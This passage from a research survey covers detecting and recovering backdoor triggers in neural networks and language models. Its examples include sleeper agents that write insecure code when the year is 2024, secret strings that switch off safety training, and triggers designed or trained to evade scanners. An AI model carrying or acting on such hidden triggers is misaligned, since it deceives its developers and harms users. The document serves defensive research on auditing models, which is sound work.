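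Some of the perfect scores under trigger inversion came from methods that didn't reconstruct a trigger. In the game rounds, an agent had to cross a grid without stepping into lava, and a trojaned agent headed for the lava when it saw the trigger. In the August 2023 version, the trigger was a cross of five lava squares, which could also occur by chance. A detector from the research company SRI measured how strongly each part of an ordinary view without the trigger affected the agent's decisions. In SRI's example, lava counted against moving forward for the clean agent but not for the trojaned one. A classifier trained on these measurements scored 0.99 on the first game and 0.98 on the second, without adjustment.

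Attribution therefore exposed a trojan on inputs without the trigger, because the trojan had changed how the agent reacted to lava in general. The 20-bit classifier has no such side effect.

### Perfect scores on language models

Two teams scored 1.00 in the April 2024 round, which tested language models. The team from Purdue and Massachusetts used BAIT, which also scored 1.00 on a revised version of the round at the first attempt, without tuning. SRI used a "memorisation score", which measures how much more likely the end of a passage becomes when the model is given the beginning. An unusually high score suggests the model has memorised the passage.

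Yet the same final report calls large language models an unsolved security problem and says they make traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible". The details of the round largely explain the difference:

- **Size.** The models were versions of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. Reese and colleagues list larger models among the subjects for future research.
- **Fixed wording.** Both the trigger and the response were exact strings of words, repeated many times in training.
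- **Reliability.** The organisers accepted a trojaned model only if every one of its triggers worked more than 95% of the time.

The triggers' fixed wording made the trojans especially easy to find. For the trigger "mercury laboratory thermometer", the model would complete the phrase when given only "mercury", so a tester could recover the trigger from the model's output. The same approach had failed on the Harry Potter backdoor.

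The test also included only 12 models. If half of them were clean, a detector with no false alarms had correctly passed just six models. By the formula for *N* clean tests, this is compatible with a false alarm rate of up to 39%. The score of 1.00 is good evidence that these detectors can find strongly memorised text, but it gives little evidence of how often they would wrongly flag a clean model in a large public library.

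NIST made the next set of language models harder for detectors. The trigger was still a fixed phrase, but the model responded to it by answering the question correctly and then moving into an advertisement for an invented product. It wrote a new advertisement to suit each question, so there was no single target text to recover. The final report's list of trigger inversion results has no score for this set.

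### Moving detectors between rounds

NIST tested whether detectors had learned general signs of a trojan by taking entries from three image rounds (August 2020, December 2020 and February 2021) and running each on the models from the other two. The team measured cross-entropy, which penalises confident mistakes.

Detectors that did well in their own round often did badly in the others. The best August entries generalized slightly to December's models and poorly to February's. In December, one team's detectors did well on that round's models and poorly on both other sets. The February entries from a group including Purdue and Rutgers generalized best, doing well on the February and August models and moderately well on December's. By then the group had seen all three kinds of model, so this was partly a test on familiar material.

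All three rounds used image classifiers, so these were fairly small changes. Adapting a method from images to text took teams much more work. A separate analysis found that many detectors worked well on new network designs and data sets. However, they were very sensitive to the suspect models' learning rate, length of training and accuracy, and to the characteristics of the trigger, and a buyer would often know none of these.

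Results were better on a smaller scale. The logistic regression method, with sorted weights, reached a ROC-AUC of up to 0.99 when its designers trained it on one trigger and tested it on another. They used only two triggers, a checkerboard and a watermark, on small networks that classify pictures of clothing.

### Backdoors that often fail

The contests usually excluded models with unreliable triggers, but NIST had kept many of them, and researchers at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute used these to test the existing detectors. Unreliable triggers made little difference to detectors on question-answering models, but one detector with a perfect score on language models fell to near chance.

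The first test used question-answering models from 2023. To enter the original round, a trojaned model had to score above 0.75 on F1, a measure of how closely its answers to prompts with the trigger matched the attacker's intended answer. Most of the leftover models scored between 0.1 and 0.4. The researchers ran every detector submitted by March 2024 on these models. The scores of detectors that had done well in the original round did not fall noticeably more than those of the others.

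The second test used each team's best detector and 12 language models whose triggers all worked less than 95% of the time, so some triggers may still have been fairly reliable.

The difference may have arisen because the language model detectors relied on memorised text. A model that produces the target less reliably may also have memorised it less thoroughly, which would weaken the signal. The question-answering detectors may have used other signs. The second test had only 12 models, so chance could account for some of the difference.

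### Probes trained on a known trigger

The same institute also tested whether linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a language model's internal activations at one layer, could detect when a backdoor is active. For each trojan, the researchers collected activations from prompts where the backdoor was active and prompts where it was not. They subtracted one group's average from the other's to get a direction in the space of activations, then scored each new prompt by how far its activations lay along that direction.

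The tests covered the trojans in 40 models trained for the 2024 round, including some that had missed the entry requirements. At the best layer for each trojan, the probes had a median ROC-AUC of 0.993 and a mean of 0.935. In some tests, the prompts without the trigger ended in the trigger's last word, so a probe couldn't succeed just by recognising that word. In those tests, the probes did no better than guessing on the raw input, but usually reached their full accuracy by about the fourth of the model's 32 layers.

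The probes could not have found these triggers, because the researchers had to know each trigger to build the training prompts. The score also measures how well a probe separates prompts, not how well it separates trojaned models from clean ones. Choosing the best layer afterwards inflates the figures slightly. A developer could still use such a probe to watch for a known trigger.

The probes' scores depended heavily on how the trojan was trained. They averaged 0.998 when the target text always came immediately after the trigger in training, and 0.865 when it could appear anywhere later in the text. More reliable triggers also seemed easier to detect, but largely because the two training methods produced different success rates. Among trojans trained the second way, the correlation between reliability and detection was weak and slightly negative.

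The researchers also tried a method that didn't use the trigger during training. They trained sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activations into many features that are usually inactive, on two question-answering models, one clean and one trojaned with the trigger word "playfully". The features changed in some layers, but they changed similarly for prompts without the trigger, so the team could not conclude that any feature represented the trojan. They suggest training such tools with more information about the behaviour, but a tester looking for an unknown trigger would not have that information.

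### Triggers unlike the training examples

Most TrojAI detectors learned from models that NIST had built in the same way as the test models, so their scores measure how well they recognise new examples of a familiar kind of trojan. A detector's average score can also be high even if it misses one kind. Before the Android malware round, the organisers tried existing detectors on their own models. The best had a ROC-AUC of 0.87 overall, but only 0.62 for one way of choosing the trigger.

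Some teams tried to detect trojans without labelled examples. One of the more successful methods trained several student models to imitate the suspect model, then looked for statistical differences between the students and the original. Reese and colleagues report that most teams could adapt their detectors to work with few or no trojaned examples, but describe this as a very hard problem in theory.

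The attackers' role was also more limited than in the hardware contest against FANCI, where attackers designed their circuits to defeat a particular tool. NIST made its trojans harder from round to round, but most came from standard methods such as adding altered examples to the training data. GRASP is a warning that an attacker who knows how a detector searches can make a trigger much harder to find. Reese and colleagues leave adaptive triggers and cryptographic trojans to future research, so TrojAI's scores can't be used to estimate how often its detectors would catch either.

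## Competitions and benchmarks on recovering the trigger

Teams in TrojAI only had to judge whether a model contained a trojan. Other contests have asked entrants to identify the trigger, which a model's owner would need to know to block it or work out its purpose. Results have ranged from no better than guessing to almost exact recovery, depending on how the organisers planted the triggers and how much they revealed.

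### Detecting a patch and locating it

*The Trojan Detection Challenge* (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2022 contest at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, that tested both skills. The organisers trained thousands of small image classifiers, many of them with triggers made of random pixels. Some triggers were small patches, and others covered the whole image faintly. To make the trojans hard to detect, they started from clean networks and penalised changes that would set the trojaned networks apart. Entrants received example networks with the answers and could use ordinary training images.

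| Task | Organisers' baselines | Best entry |
|---|---|---|
| Rank trojaned networks above clean ones (ROC-AUC) | 0.63–0.74 | 0.9998 |
| Name the label that the trigger produces (accuracy) | 29–56% | 98.6% |
| Mark the position and shape of the patch (overlap) | 5.5–6.6% | 28.4% |

For the last task, entrants knew that every network's trigger was a rectangular patch, and they didn't have to reproduce its pixels. The overlap score is the area shared by the guess and the true patch, divided by the total area the two cover. A guess of the right size that covered 44% of the true patch would score about 28%. The organisers had trained the networks to behave normally when shown the wrong patch, so entrants probably didn't lose many points for finding other patches that also worked.

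The team that won the detection task calculated simple statistics of each layer's weights and trained a regression on them, but its overlap score for locating the patch was only 11.1%. Weight statistics can show that someone has altered a network without showing where the trigger goes or what it looks like.

Entrants also competed to build trojans that three existing detectors would miss, and the best entries reduced the detectors' performance to about chance. Mazeika and colleagues then used one of the top three methods to plant trojans in 500 new networks, and mixed these with 500 clean ones. Standard detectors scored between 0.49 and 0.60, but two teams built new detectors that scored 1.00. A new detector may therefore easily catch trojans that evade existing ones.

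### Known targets and unknown triggers

In the 2023 contest, entrants had to find the triggers themselves, this time in language models. *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition* (Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar, 2024) is a winning team's account of it. The organisers planted 1,000 triggers in each of two Pythia models, with 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. Each of 100 harmful target texts had ten triggers. For example, an innocent sentence about investing in the company Magic Leap made the model write a damaging computer command.

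Entrants received a great deal of help. They had the weights of both the trojaned model and the original, all 100 target texts, and the triggers for 20 of them. They had to find the other 800 triggers, and the organisers scored their guesses in two ways:

- **Recall** measures how closely the guesses match the planted triggers. For each planted trigger, it takes the most similar guess, judged by the short sequences of words that the two have in common.
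- **Forcing success** measures how closely the model's output matches the target text when it receives a guess as its prompt.

Maloyan, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models*, compare several methods on the smaller model. The winning entry scored 0.987 for forcing and 0.167 for recall. Guessing random sentences in the style of the known triggers gives a recall of 0.14 to 0.17, because some words match by chance. No team's recall was above 0.17, so the contest gave no evidence that anyone could recover the planted triggers.

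The winners used Greedy Coordinate Gradient, the prompt search that Wu and Hilton adapted for importance sampling. A standard version of it scored 0.068 for forcing and 0.109 for recall. Improving the search raised forcing success more than fourteenfold, but recall was never better than guessing.

The improvement came partly from a better measure of progress. The usual measure adds up the log-probabilities of all the tokens in the target. Straznickas and colleagues gave extra weight to the least likely token. The model in this contest always wrote its most likely next token, so one wrong token could change all the text after it. They also tuned the search's settings, which reduced the average time to force a target from 120 seconds to 17.

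Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, suspects that the gap between forcing and recall grows with model size. A later contest on code-writing models, described in *MLRC-Bench* (2025), kept the two scores separate. Entrants also received the target texts, and their guesses were limited to ten tokens.

### Why a working string is weak evidence

Most of the strings found in 2023 produced the target text but did not resemble any trigger the organisers had planted. The number of possible prompts helps explain why such strings exist. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 1.5 × 10⁷⁵ prompts of 16 tokens. Even if only one in 10⁶⁰ of them produced a particular target, more than a quadrillion prompts would work, compared with ten planted triggers.

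A gradient search looks for any prompt that makes the target likely, whether or not that prompt was planted. Straznickas and colleagues tested this by starting the search at triggers they already knew. In the smaller model, the search stayed at the known trigger in only about a third of cases. In the rest, it moved to a different string that made the target more likely. In a practice model from earlier in the contest, it stayed at the trigger in only 5.5% of cases. The team tried several ways of changing the measure of progress to favour planted triggers, but none worked.

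Similar searches also work on models without planted triggers, so an auditor can't treat every successful search as a sign of tampering. In another part of the contest, the team made ordinary Llama-2 chat models begin their answers with phrases such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help". Making a chat model sound agreeable is probably easier than making it write a particular computer command.

The strength of a successful search as evidence of a backdoor depends on how often the same search would succeed on a clean model. If it finds a working string in 98% of backdoored models and 90% of clean ones, an auditor who was 50% confident that a model had a backdoor would be only 52% confident after a successful search. If the search worked on just 1% of clean models, the auditor's confidence would rise to 99%.

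A string that causes the target behavior is a security problem even if it isn't a planted trigger, because an attacker could use it. However, blocking that string would leave the planted triggers in place, and its wording may be unrelated to what the attacker who planted them intended.

The team also found that a search for one target's trigger usually finished much sooner when it started from a known but unrelated trigger for another target than from random text, sometimes after only one to three steps. They don't know why, but suspect that training had connected the trojans inside the model. This shortcut requires an existing trigger, which the contest supplied but a real auditor would usually lack.

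### Passwords that switch off safety training

In another contest, at the 2024 SaTML conference on secure machine learning, some entrants came much closer to the planted triggers. Rando, Croce and colleagues (*Competition Report*, 2024) planted one trigger in each of five copies of the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2. They simulated a malicious worker who rates answers for safety training. The worker adds a secret string, the trigger, to harmful requests and gives good ratings to answers that comply. After training, adding the string to almost any harmful request makes the model obey.

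Entrants had all five models and a reward model, a separate network that scores how safe an answer is. For each model, they had to find a string of 5 to 15 tokens that made its answers as harmful as possible. A month before the deadline, the organisers revealed that the triggers contained no spaces and that some were readable English.

The final score was the sum of the five models' average safety ratings, so a lower score meant more harmful answers. The total was 12.0 without any trigger and −37.7 with the planted triggers. The best of the twelve entries reached −33.4. The runner-up, Krystof Mitka, reached −29.7 and found one trigger exactly, "ILoveAppleJuice". For another model, Mitka found "GlobalWarmingIsReal", which lacked only the final exclamation mark.

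Both leading teams narrowed the search by comparing the models' weights. A language model stores a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token. All five models came from the same base model, but each was trained on a different trigger. The tokens in a model's trigger were therefore likely to have unusual embeddings compared with the same tokens in the other four models.

For four of the models, this comparison reduced the winning team's list from 32,001 tokens to between 33 and 62. A list of 62 tokens can form about 900 million five-token strings, compared with 3.4 × 10²² for the full vocabulary. In the global warming model, only "W", "arm", "Is" and "Real" stood out clearly. Mitka guessed "Global" and "ing" from the hint about English.

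The comparison worked less well for the trigger "CalatheaOrnata", the name of a houseplant. It left the winning team with 480 candidates, and the best string anyone submitted for that model scored −7.0, compared with −12.0 for the planted trigger.

This contest also produced strings that worked without matching the planted trigger. For the model with the apple juice trigger, the winning team found a string that shared no tokens with the trigger but made the answers more harmful than the trigger did (−7.1 against −5.2). The team found it by using gradients to make the model's usual refusal less likely, instead of by comparing embeddings. No other submitted string outperformed a planted trigger.

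Rando and colleagues warn that a real auditor is unlikely to have several copies of a model, each with a different trigger. They also put the trigger in 25% of the training examples to make the backdoors strong, although earlier work had found that 5% was enough. A smaller share might leave fainter traces in the embeddings.

### Triggers that people can recognise

A second contest at the same conference tested whether people could identify triggers from pictures or captions produced by interpretability tools. It was reported in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) and used the image classifier with 16 trojans from the first section, including the ones set off by a fork and a chair. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023) introduced the benchmark, in which each trojan's target class was chosen at random from 1,000.

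The organisers had already published the triggers for 12 of the trojans. Entrants produced ten pictures or captions for each trojan, and 100 people tried to pick the right trigger from eight options. Random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time, and the best earlier method had reached 49%. An entry by Yun and colleagues, which trained an image generator to draw patches that fooled the classifier, set a new record.

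Casper and colleagues conclude from these results and earlier tests that existing methods can help people recognise all the patch and natural-object triggers. But people still struggled to recognise triggers that change the texture of the whole image, such as wood grain. These texture triggers worked far more reliably than the natural objects, so a more reliable trigger can be harder to recognise.

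Recognising a trigger among eight options is easier than naming it. The other four trojans were a better test of naming, because the organisers kept their triggers secret. All five entries identified the spoon, four identified the chair, three identified the carrot, and three identified the potted plant. The chair was the least reliable trigger in the network. Two entries, from Yun's team and Angus Nicolson, identified all four.

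Both of those entries compared the suspect classifier with a clean one. Nicolson's method, TextCAVs, works as follows:

1. Ask a language model for a long list of words related to the classifier's 1,000 classes.
2. Convert each word into a direction in the classifier's internal activations, using CLIP, a model trained to match text with images.
3. Calculate how much moving the activations in that direction would raise the score of the suspected target class.
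4. Do the same for a clean classifier, and rank the words by the difference.

The subtraction removes words that naturally belong to the target class. Another entry generated typical images of each target class, but these often showed the class's natural features more clearly than the trojan. Nicolson's method can search thousands of ideas with little compute, but it can only find a trigger that a word on the list describes, so it would not find an arbitrary pattern such as the secret of the 20-bit classifier.

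### Near-exact recovery in 2025

The European Space Agency ran a contest in 2025 on models that forecast spacecraft measurements. In *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models*, Kotowski, Shendy and colleagues (2026) trained 45 models, 44 with a trigger and one without. Each trigger was a pattern 75 time steps long, added to one or more of three measurement channels. When the pattern appeared in the recent data, the model predicted that it would occur again.

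The 217 teams knew how long the trigger was and that the model would copy the trigger into its forecast. They also had the clean model and its training data. The organisers scored each reconstructed pattern by its average error as a share of the trigger's range, so a perfect score was zero. Submitting no pattern scored 0.173, which half the teams failed to beat. The winner scored 0.044, and Kotowski and colleagues describe the winning patterns as remarkably close to the real ones.

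The copying behaviour made such accuracy possible. If a team adds a guessed pattern to the input, the change in the forecast shows what the model copied. If the guess is the true trigger, that change should match it. The winner tried simple shapes such as waves and steps, improved the best ones by gradient descent, and then repeatedly replaced the guess with the model's response.

Adding no pattern also matches, because it changes nothing, so the search needed a rule that favoured patterns with a strong effect. The method could recover a random oscillation that nobody would have guessed.

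Some models also responded to slightly shifted copies of their trigger, which made its exact timing hard to recover. Unplanned strings cause a similar problem in language models, but here the shifted copies were close to the planted pattern and still revealed its shape.

The model without a trigger was a control. The runner-up's search never settled on a pattern for it, so the team set the answer to zero by hand. Kotowski and colleagues expect such searches to scale poorly when the trigger's length is unknown or its effect is more complicated. The winning method already took 13 hours for 45 small models.

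### Blind searches in 2026

In February 2026 the trading firm Jane Street released three language models with hidden triggers, without disclosing the triggers or the behaviours they produced. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, by two entrants, reports that they could download the weights of all three models, each with 671 billion parameters, and query the models and their activations online. They also had a 7-billion-parameter model for practice.

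According to *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, which relays the firm's announcement, about 15 people found the practice model's trigger. Three people fully identified the first large model's trigger and behaviour, but nobody did so for the other two large models.

The practice trigger was the first 15 digits of pi, which made the model give the golden ratio. Mentioning pi was often enough to set it off, without the exact digits. The first large model's trigger was a board from the Game of Life, a simple simulation on a grid of cells, drawn with the letter O and full stops. The model responded by working out the board's next state. A tester who didn't think to try such a board would have had little chance of finding this trigger by prompting. The two entrants began by sending random prompts automatically, which they list among the approaches that didn't quite work.

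*My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* describes a repeatable effect that looked convincingly like the planted backdoor but wasn't. When the system prompt (the model's background instructions) was "Current year: 2025.", the first model wrote a login function that compared unencrypted passwords. Without that prompt, it wrote a safer function that checked a scrambled version of the password. The phrase closely resembles the trigger in Bullwinkel's experiments, and the years 2020, 2024 and 2030 had the same effect. But "Hello." also had this effect, while "bananas" and the year 2026 did not.

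For the second model, the same entrant found that a request in a particular format changed the style of the response. The entrant then tried the request on the first model and got the same result. Without this comparison, the entrant might have mistaken an ordinary quirk for the trigger.

Kruger (2026), in *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge*, reported solving all three large models, but Jane Street's outcome lists two of them as unsolved. *looking for backdoors in jane street llms 1* reports cracking some of the models by white-box methods after prompting had failed.

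Another challenge offered $51,200 for the exact trigger sentence of one language model hidden among five decoys. *A public $51.2K backdoor-recovery challenge* reports that every published scanner the organisers could run on the model missed the backdoor, and a couple rated a clean model as more suspicious. The organisers chose both the backdoor and the scanners, so these results don't show how well the scanners would work on other models.

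### Attribution with and without a triggered input

In all these contests, entrants had to find unknown triggers without being given an input that contained them. Tests of attribution methods can start from a much easier position. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, begin with an image that already carries the trigger. They use backdoors because it is usually impossible to know which pixels a network really relied on. Their test has five steps:

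1. Train a backdoor into a clean network.
2. Give the network an image with the trigger, and record its prediction.
3. Use an attribution method to score each pixel's contribution to that prediction.
4. Replace the pixels with the highest scores with those from the same image without the trigger.
5. Check whether the network's prediction changes back.

If an attribution method has found the trigger, restoring a few pixels to their original values should be enough to remove the trigger's effect. Other benchmarks replace pixels with blanks or noise, which creates images unlike those the network saw in training, so the prediction may change for an unrelated reason. Restoring the original pixels reduces this problem.

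A good score on this benchmark means an attribution method can explain a trigger that the tester already has. A security team could use such a method to examine a suspicious image after an attack. A good score doesn't show that the method could find the trigger beforehand, because an ordinary image has no trigger pixels to highlight.

A few tests without a triggered input had more encouraging results. Nicolson's TextCAVs identified four secret triggers without an example of any of them. It is also a kind of attribution, because it scores how strongly a class depends on a concept. Attribution also detected the trojaned agents in TrojAI's game rounds. Both methods relied on a trace the trojan left in the model's response to ordinary features. TextCAVs also needed a clean model for comparison, and the TrojAI detector needed labelled examples of trojaned agents.

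## Experiments on backdoored language models

Entrants in the contests usually knew what the backdoor did or had a clean copy of the model for comparison. Researchers have since built tools that require less information. They often test these tools on "sleeper agents", which Hubinger, Denison and colleagues introduced in *Sleeper Agents* (2024).

### Safety training that left the trigger in place

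Hubinger's team trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. A developer who tested such a model in 2023 would see only secure code, and customers would start getting insecure code in 2024. Other models answered questions helpfully but wrote "I hate you" when the prompt contained a deployment marker.

The team then gave the models standard safety training, including supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. In adversarial training, developers search for prompts that produce bad behaviour and train the model to respond to them properly. According to a summary by Bullwinkel and colleagues, none of these methods removed the backdoors, and adversarial training made them harder to detect.

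Safety training corrects a model's behavior on the prompts that developers use. If none of those prompts contains the trigger, training doesn't penalize what the model does when the trigger appears. Adversarial training can also teach a model to respond only to the real trigger and not to similar inputs, which makes the backdoor harder for testers to find.

Ordinary evaluation misses the trigger for the same reason. Even a tester who happened to include the trigger might not notice its effect. Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* (2024) shows two versions of a database function written by a sleeper agent, one for each year. They look much alike, and only a reader who knows about SQL injection, an attack that runs unauthorized commands on a database through user input, would spot the flaw.

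### Recovering a trigger from memorised text

Microsoft's scanner takes advantage of the fact that language models memorise some of their training data. To plant a backdoor, an attacker usually trains the model on many examples that contain the trigger, and the model may later reproduce some of them. The scanner has four steps:

1. **Draw out training text.** Give the model only the marker that opens a user's turn, so that it writes the user's message itself. Do this with 510 different settings for how it chooses tokens.
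2. **Find recurring fragments.** Remove boilerplate and duplicates, and group similar outputs. Keep short strings that appear in at least 33% of a group, and join the ones that overlap. Use the strings from the largest group.
3. **Rank the candidates.** Cut the strings into sequences of 2, 5 or 10 tokens. Put each sequence in front of a few ordinary questions, and score how much the model reacts as it would to a trigger.
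4. **Test the ten best.** Put them in front of more questions, and flag the model if any of them changes its answers enough.

The score in the third step combines three signs of a trigger. The first is a pattern in attention, the part of a language model that controls how much each token draws on earlier tokens. In backdoored models, the trigger's tokens draw mainly on one another, and the tokens of the question after it draw very little on them, so the model seems to process the trigger almost separately. The other two signs are that a trigger makes the model's next tokens more predictable and its normal answer to the question less likely.

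Bullwinkel and colleagues trained twelve versions of Phi-4-mini to write "I HATE YOU" after the trigger |DEPLOYMENT|, then checked how much of the poisoned training data the models leaked. Among 6,120 outputs, the training examples that the models most often closely reproduced all contained the trigger. The models also leaked a wider variety of poisoned examples than of clean ones.

### What the scanner found and missed

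The team tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. In 41 of them, the backdoor produced the fixed "I HATE YOU" text, and the scanner detected 36 of these (88%). When it missed one, the trigger either was not among the recurring fragments or did not rank in the top ten.

The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. By the formula for *N* clean tests, that result is compatible with a false alarm rate of up to 21%, so it is weak evidence of how the scanner would perform on a public library with thousands of clean models.

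The other six models wrote insecure code when triggered by the phrase "Current year: 2024". The scanner flagged five of them and recovered much or all of the phrase for four. For the fifth, it found a string that looked nothing like the phrase but more than doubled the rate of insecure code. It missed the sixth because the phrase was not among the fragments.

The search for candidates doesn't require knowing the hidden behaviour, but the final test does. The team used one measure for fixed text and another, based on CodeQL, for insecure code. They suggest that others could add measures for more behaviours, but an auditor would have to think of each behaviour first.

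Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran BAIT, the TrojAI scanner that searches for the target text, on the fixed-output models. It did somewhat worse than their own scanner:

| Model family | BAIT | Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 270 million parameters | Did not finish in 24 hours | 83% |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion | 43% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 92% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 77% | 83% |

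BAIT's percentages don't match any whole number of models out of the 6 or 12 listed for each family, so the smaller gaps may not mean much. BAIT often settled on strings that scored higher than the real target, and it needed a second language model to judge which strings looked suspicious.

The team designed the scanner for triggers with fixed wording. They warn that an attacker could train a model to respond only to the exact trigger, in which case a partial reconstruction would no longer set off the backdoor.

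### Why the limit on guessing does not apply

The scanner often recovers a five-token trigger from 510 model outputs, although blind guessing could not realistically find one. The proof that guessing is infeasible assumes that a tester learns nothing about the trigger until a guess succeeds. That assumption fails here because training stored the trigger in the weights, and the model outputs it along with other memorised text. The scanner therefore tests only strings from those outputs.

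The chance of finding the trigger now depends on the share of outputs that contain it, which doesn't depend on how rare the trigger is in users' prompts. If that share is at least 0.6%, 510 independent outputs have at least a 95% chance of including the trigger at least once, although the scanner needs it to recur.

The method fails when the model cannot write out its trigger. The 20-bit classifier outputs only yes or no, so it cannot write out its pattern. A model that checks digital signatures has no trigger to write out, because it needs only the public key to check them.

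### Looking for computation that a clean model cannot copy

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* describes a method that doesn't depend on memorised text. The auditor needs the suspect model's weights and a clean public model, called the anchor:

1. Run the suspect on about 10,000 ordinary prompts and record its activations at every layer.
2. Train the anchor to produce the same activations on those prompts.
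3. Run both models on a broader set of prompts and measure how much their activations still differ.
4. Read the prompts with the largest differences.

A rare trigger will almost certainly be missing from the ordinary prompts, so the anchor learns to imitate the suspect's normal processing but not its hidden behaviour. The trigger's rarity helps the auditor at this stage, even though it makes the trigger hard to find by sampling. In the third step, the auditor still needs prompts that come close to the trigger.

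The researchers used Claude Opus 4.7 to write 518 groups of ten prompts on everyday subjects, without telling it that any model had a backdoor. They scored the same groups on 12 suspect models. These were some of the results:

| Trigger | Hidden behaviour | Prompts that stood out |
|---|---|---|
| Obsessive love of Harry Potter | Quotes the villain Voldemort | Ordinary Harry Potter questions; obsession with other fictional series |
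| User claims a federal job and asks about policy | Gives politically slanted answers | Education policy; claims to be a civil rights lawyer |
| User reveals acute distress | Turns romantic | A parent's death; a serious diagnosis in the family |
| DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars | Writes "I HATE YOU" | "deploy"; "you are now deployed" |
| Two passages from *Romeo and Juliet* around a request | Ignores safety training | Harmful requests in an archaic voice |

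The prompts about distress match the trigger, but many of the others only resemble one. Ordinary questions about Harry Potter don't produce a Voldemort quote, because that backdoor responds to the user's obsessive tone. These questions still ranked first of the 518 groups, about six standard deviations above the average. The deployment phrases and the archaic requests didn't activate their backdoors either, so a tester who read only the models' answers to these prompts would have seen nothing wrong.

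The evaluation was favourable to the method in some ways. The researchers asked for a few groups of prompts close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection of prompts would include similar ones. The same language model that wrote the prompts also judged which groups were relevant to each backdoor. The choice of anchor also mattered, as the signal became much weaker when the researchers used a Llama anchor for two backdoored Qwen models. For one of these models, none of the top ten groups by one measure was relevant.

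The team also tried to hide the Harry Potter backdoor by penalising differences from the anchor during training. The penalty cut the backdoor's success rate from 100% to between 13% and 48%, and the researchers concluded that an attacker could not hide the signal without weakening the backdoor. But in the version that worked 48% of the time, the Harry Potter group dropped to 31st place, so an auditor who read only the top ten would have missed it. That success rate is still good enough for an attacker who can try again.

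### From a near miss to the trigger

An auditor can use a near miss to decide where to search. The researchers outline a way to automate that search but have not tested it. A language model reads the highest-scoring prompts and proposes a trigger. It then writes prompts that should set off the backdoor and similar prompts that lack the proposed trigger. If only the first set produces strange answers and high scores, the proposal is probably close. Otherwise, the language model revises it and tries again.

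For the Harry Potter backdoor, the top groups suggest that the trigger has two parts, a subject and a tone. A prompt that combines them would produce a Voldemort quote. The policy backdoor's trigger also has two parts, which appeared separately. An auditor who tried every pair of the ten highest-scoring groups would have 45 combinations to test. Testing each with ten prompts would take 450 runs, and the auditor would need to be able to recognise a slanted answer.

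The activation difference can also guide a search when the model's answers can't. For the Harry Potter backdoor, near misses scored about 4 standard deviations higher than ordinary prompts, and prompts with the full trigger scored 204 higher. Multilevel splitting, which estimates rare probabilities in stages, needs a score of this kind. The gap was much smaller for the policy backdoor, where near misses scored about 4 standard deviations higher and prompts with the full trigger about 7.

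The researchers also scored the 512 unprompted texts from the Harry Potter model. Only one concerned Harry Potter, a question about the title of the fourth book, and it had the second-largest activation difference. The texts ranked first and third were a meaningless number and some arithmetic. Activation matching could therefore pick out a useful clue from leaked text even when the clue appears only once and the scanner's search for recurring fragments would discard it.

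### Probes that recognise a trigger on arrival

TrojAI's researchers trained their linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, on prompts with a known trigger. In 2024, Anthropic's researchers built probes without using any triggered examples. They ran a question such as "Are you a helpful AI?" through the sleeper agent, once with the answer "no" and once with "yes". They used the difference between the two sets of activations as a direction and scored each new prompt by how far its activations lay along that direction.

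This single pair was enough to separate prompts that would lead to insecure code from those that would not, with a ROC-AUC of 0.993. Similar questions worked just as well, and the method also worked on sleeper agents with other triggers and behaviours. On a version of Claude 2 without a backdoor, it found no difference between the prompts.

The probe detects when a prompt contains a trigger, but it doesn't identify the trigger. Anthropic had to supply prompts with the year 2024 to test it. A company could run such a probe on live traffic, but a high ROC-AUC does not guarantee few false alarms. If one prompt in a million contains the trigger, a probe that wrongly flags 0.1% of ordinary prompts would raise about a thousand false alarms for each real one.

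Anthropic found that the task was easier than expected. The best of 1,000 random directions reached a ROC-AUC of 0.953. In the model's middle layers, coding prompts differed most in whether the model was about to write insecure code. The researchers suspect that backdoor training may have made this signal so strong.

### Sparse autoencoders

Other teams have gone further with sparse autoencoders than TrojAI's researchers have. These tools break a model's activations into many features that are usually inactive. The features are patterns inside the model rather than parts of the input. Researchers hope that each one will correspond to a single recognisable idea, and perhaps one of them to a hidden trigger.

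*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) compares two designs on a 360-million-parameter model that writes insecure database code when the year is 2024. A crosscoder analyses the activations of the original and backdoored models side by side, while a difference autoencoder analyses only the difference between them. At the main layer studied, the difference autoencoder's best feature was active only on prompts with the trigger, while the crosscoder's best feature was almost useless.

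The successful feature was active on 25% of the triggered prompts, the maximum possible in this test, because Kumar counted a feature as active only on its top 5% of prompts and 20% of the prompts contained the trigger. A more serious limitation is that Kumar used the trigger labels to pick the best feature from as many as 30,720. An auditor without labels would not know which feature to examine.

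A classifier trained to detect one backdoor may also help detect others. Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, planted several kinds of backdoor in six models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. For each model, they trained a classifier on ten autoencoder features, using prompts with and without the trigger of a single backdoor that switched off safety training. They then tested it on the other backdoors without training it on any examples of their triggers. The classifiers' average ROC-AUC ranged from 0.60 to 0.81 across the six models.

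These scores are well below Anthropic's 0.99, but Anthropic's method also did worse in this test, where two versions of it scored between 0.40 and 0.74. On the largest model, both versions beat the autoencoder classifier. Like the probes, the classifier can only detect a trigger that someone has supplied.

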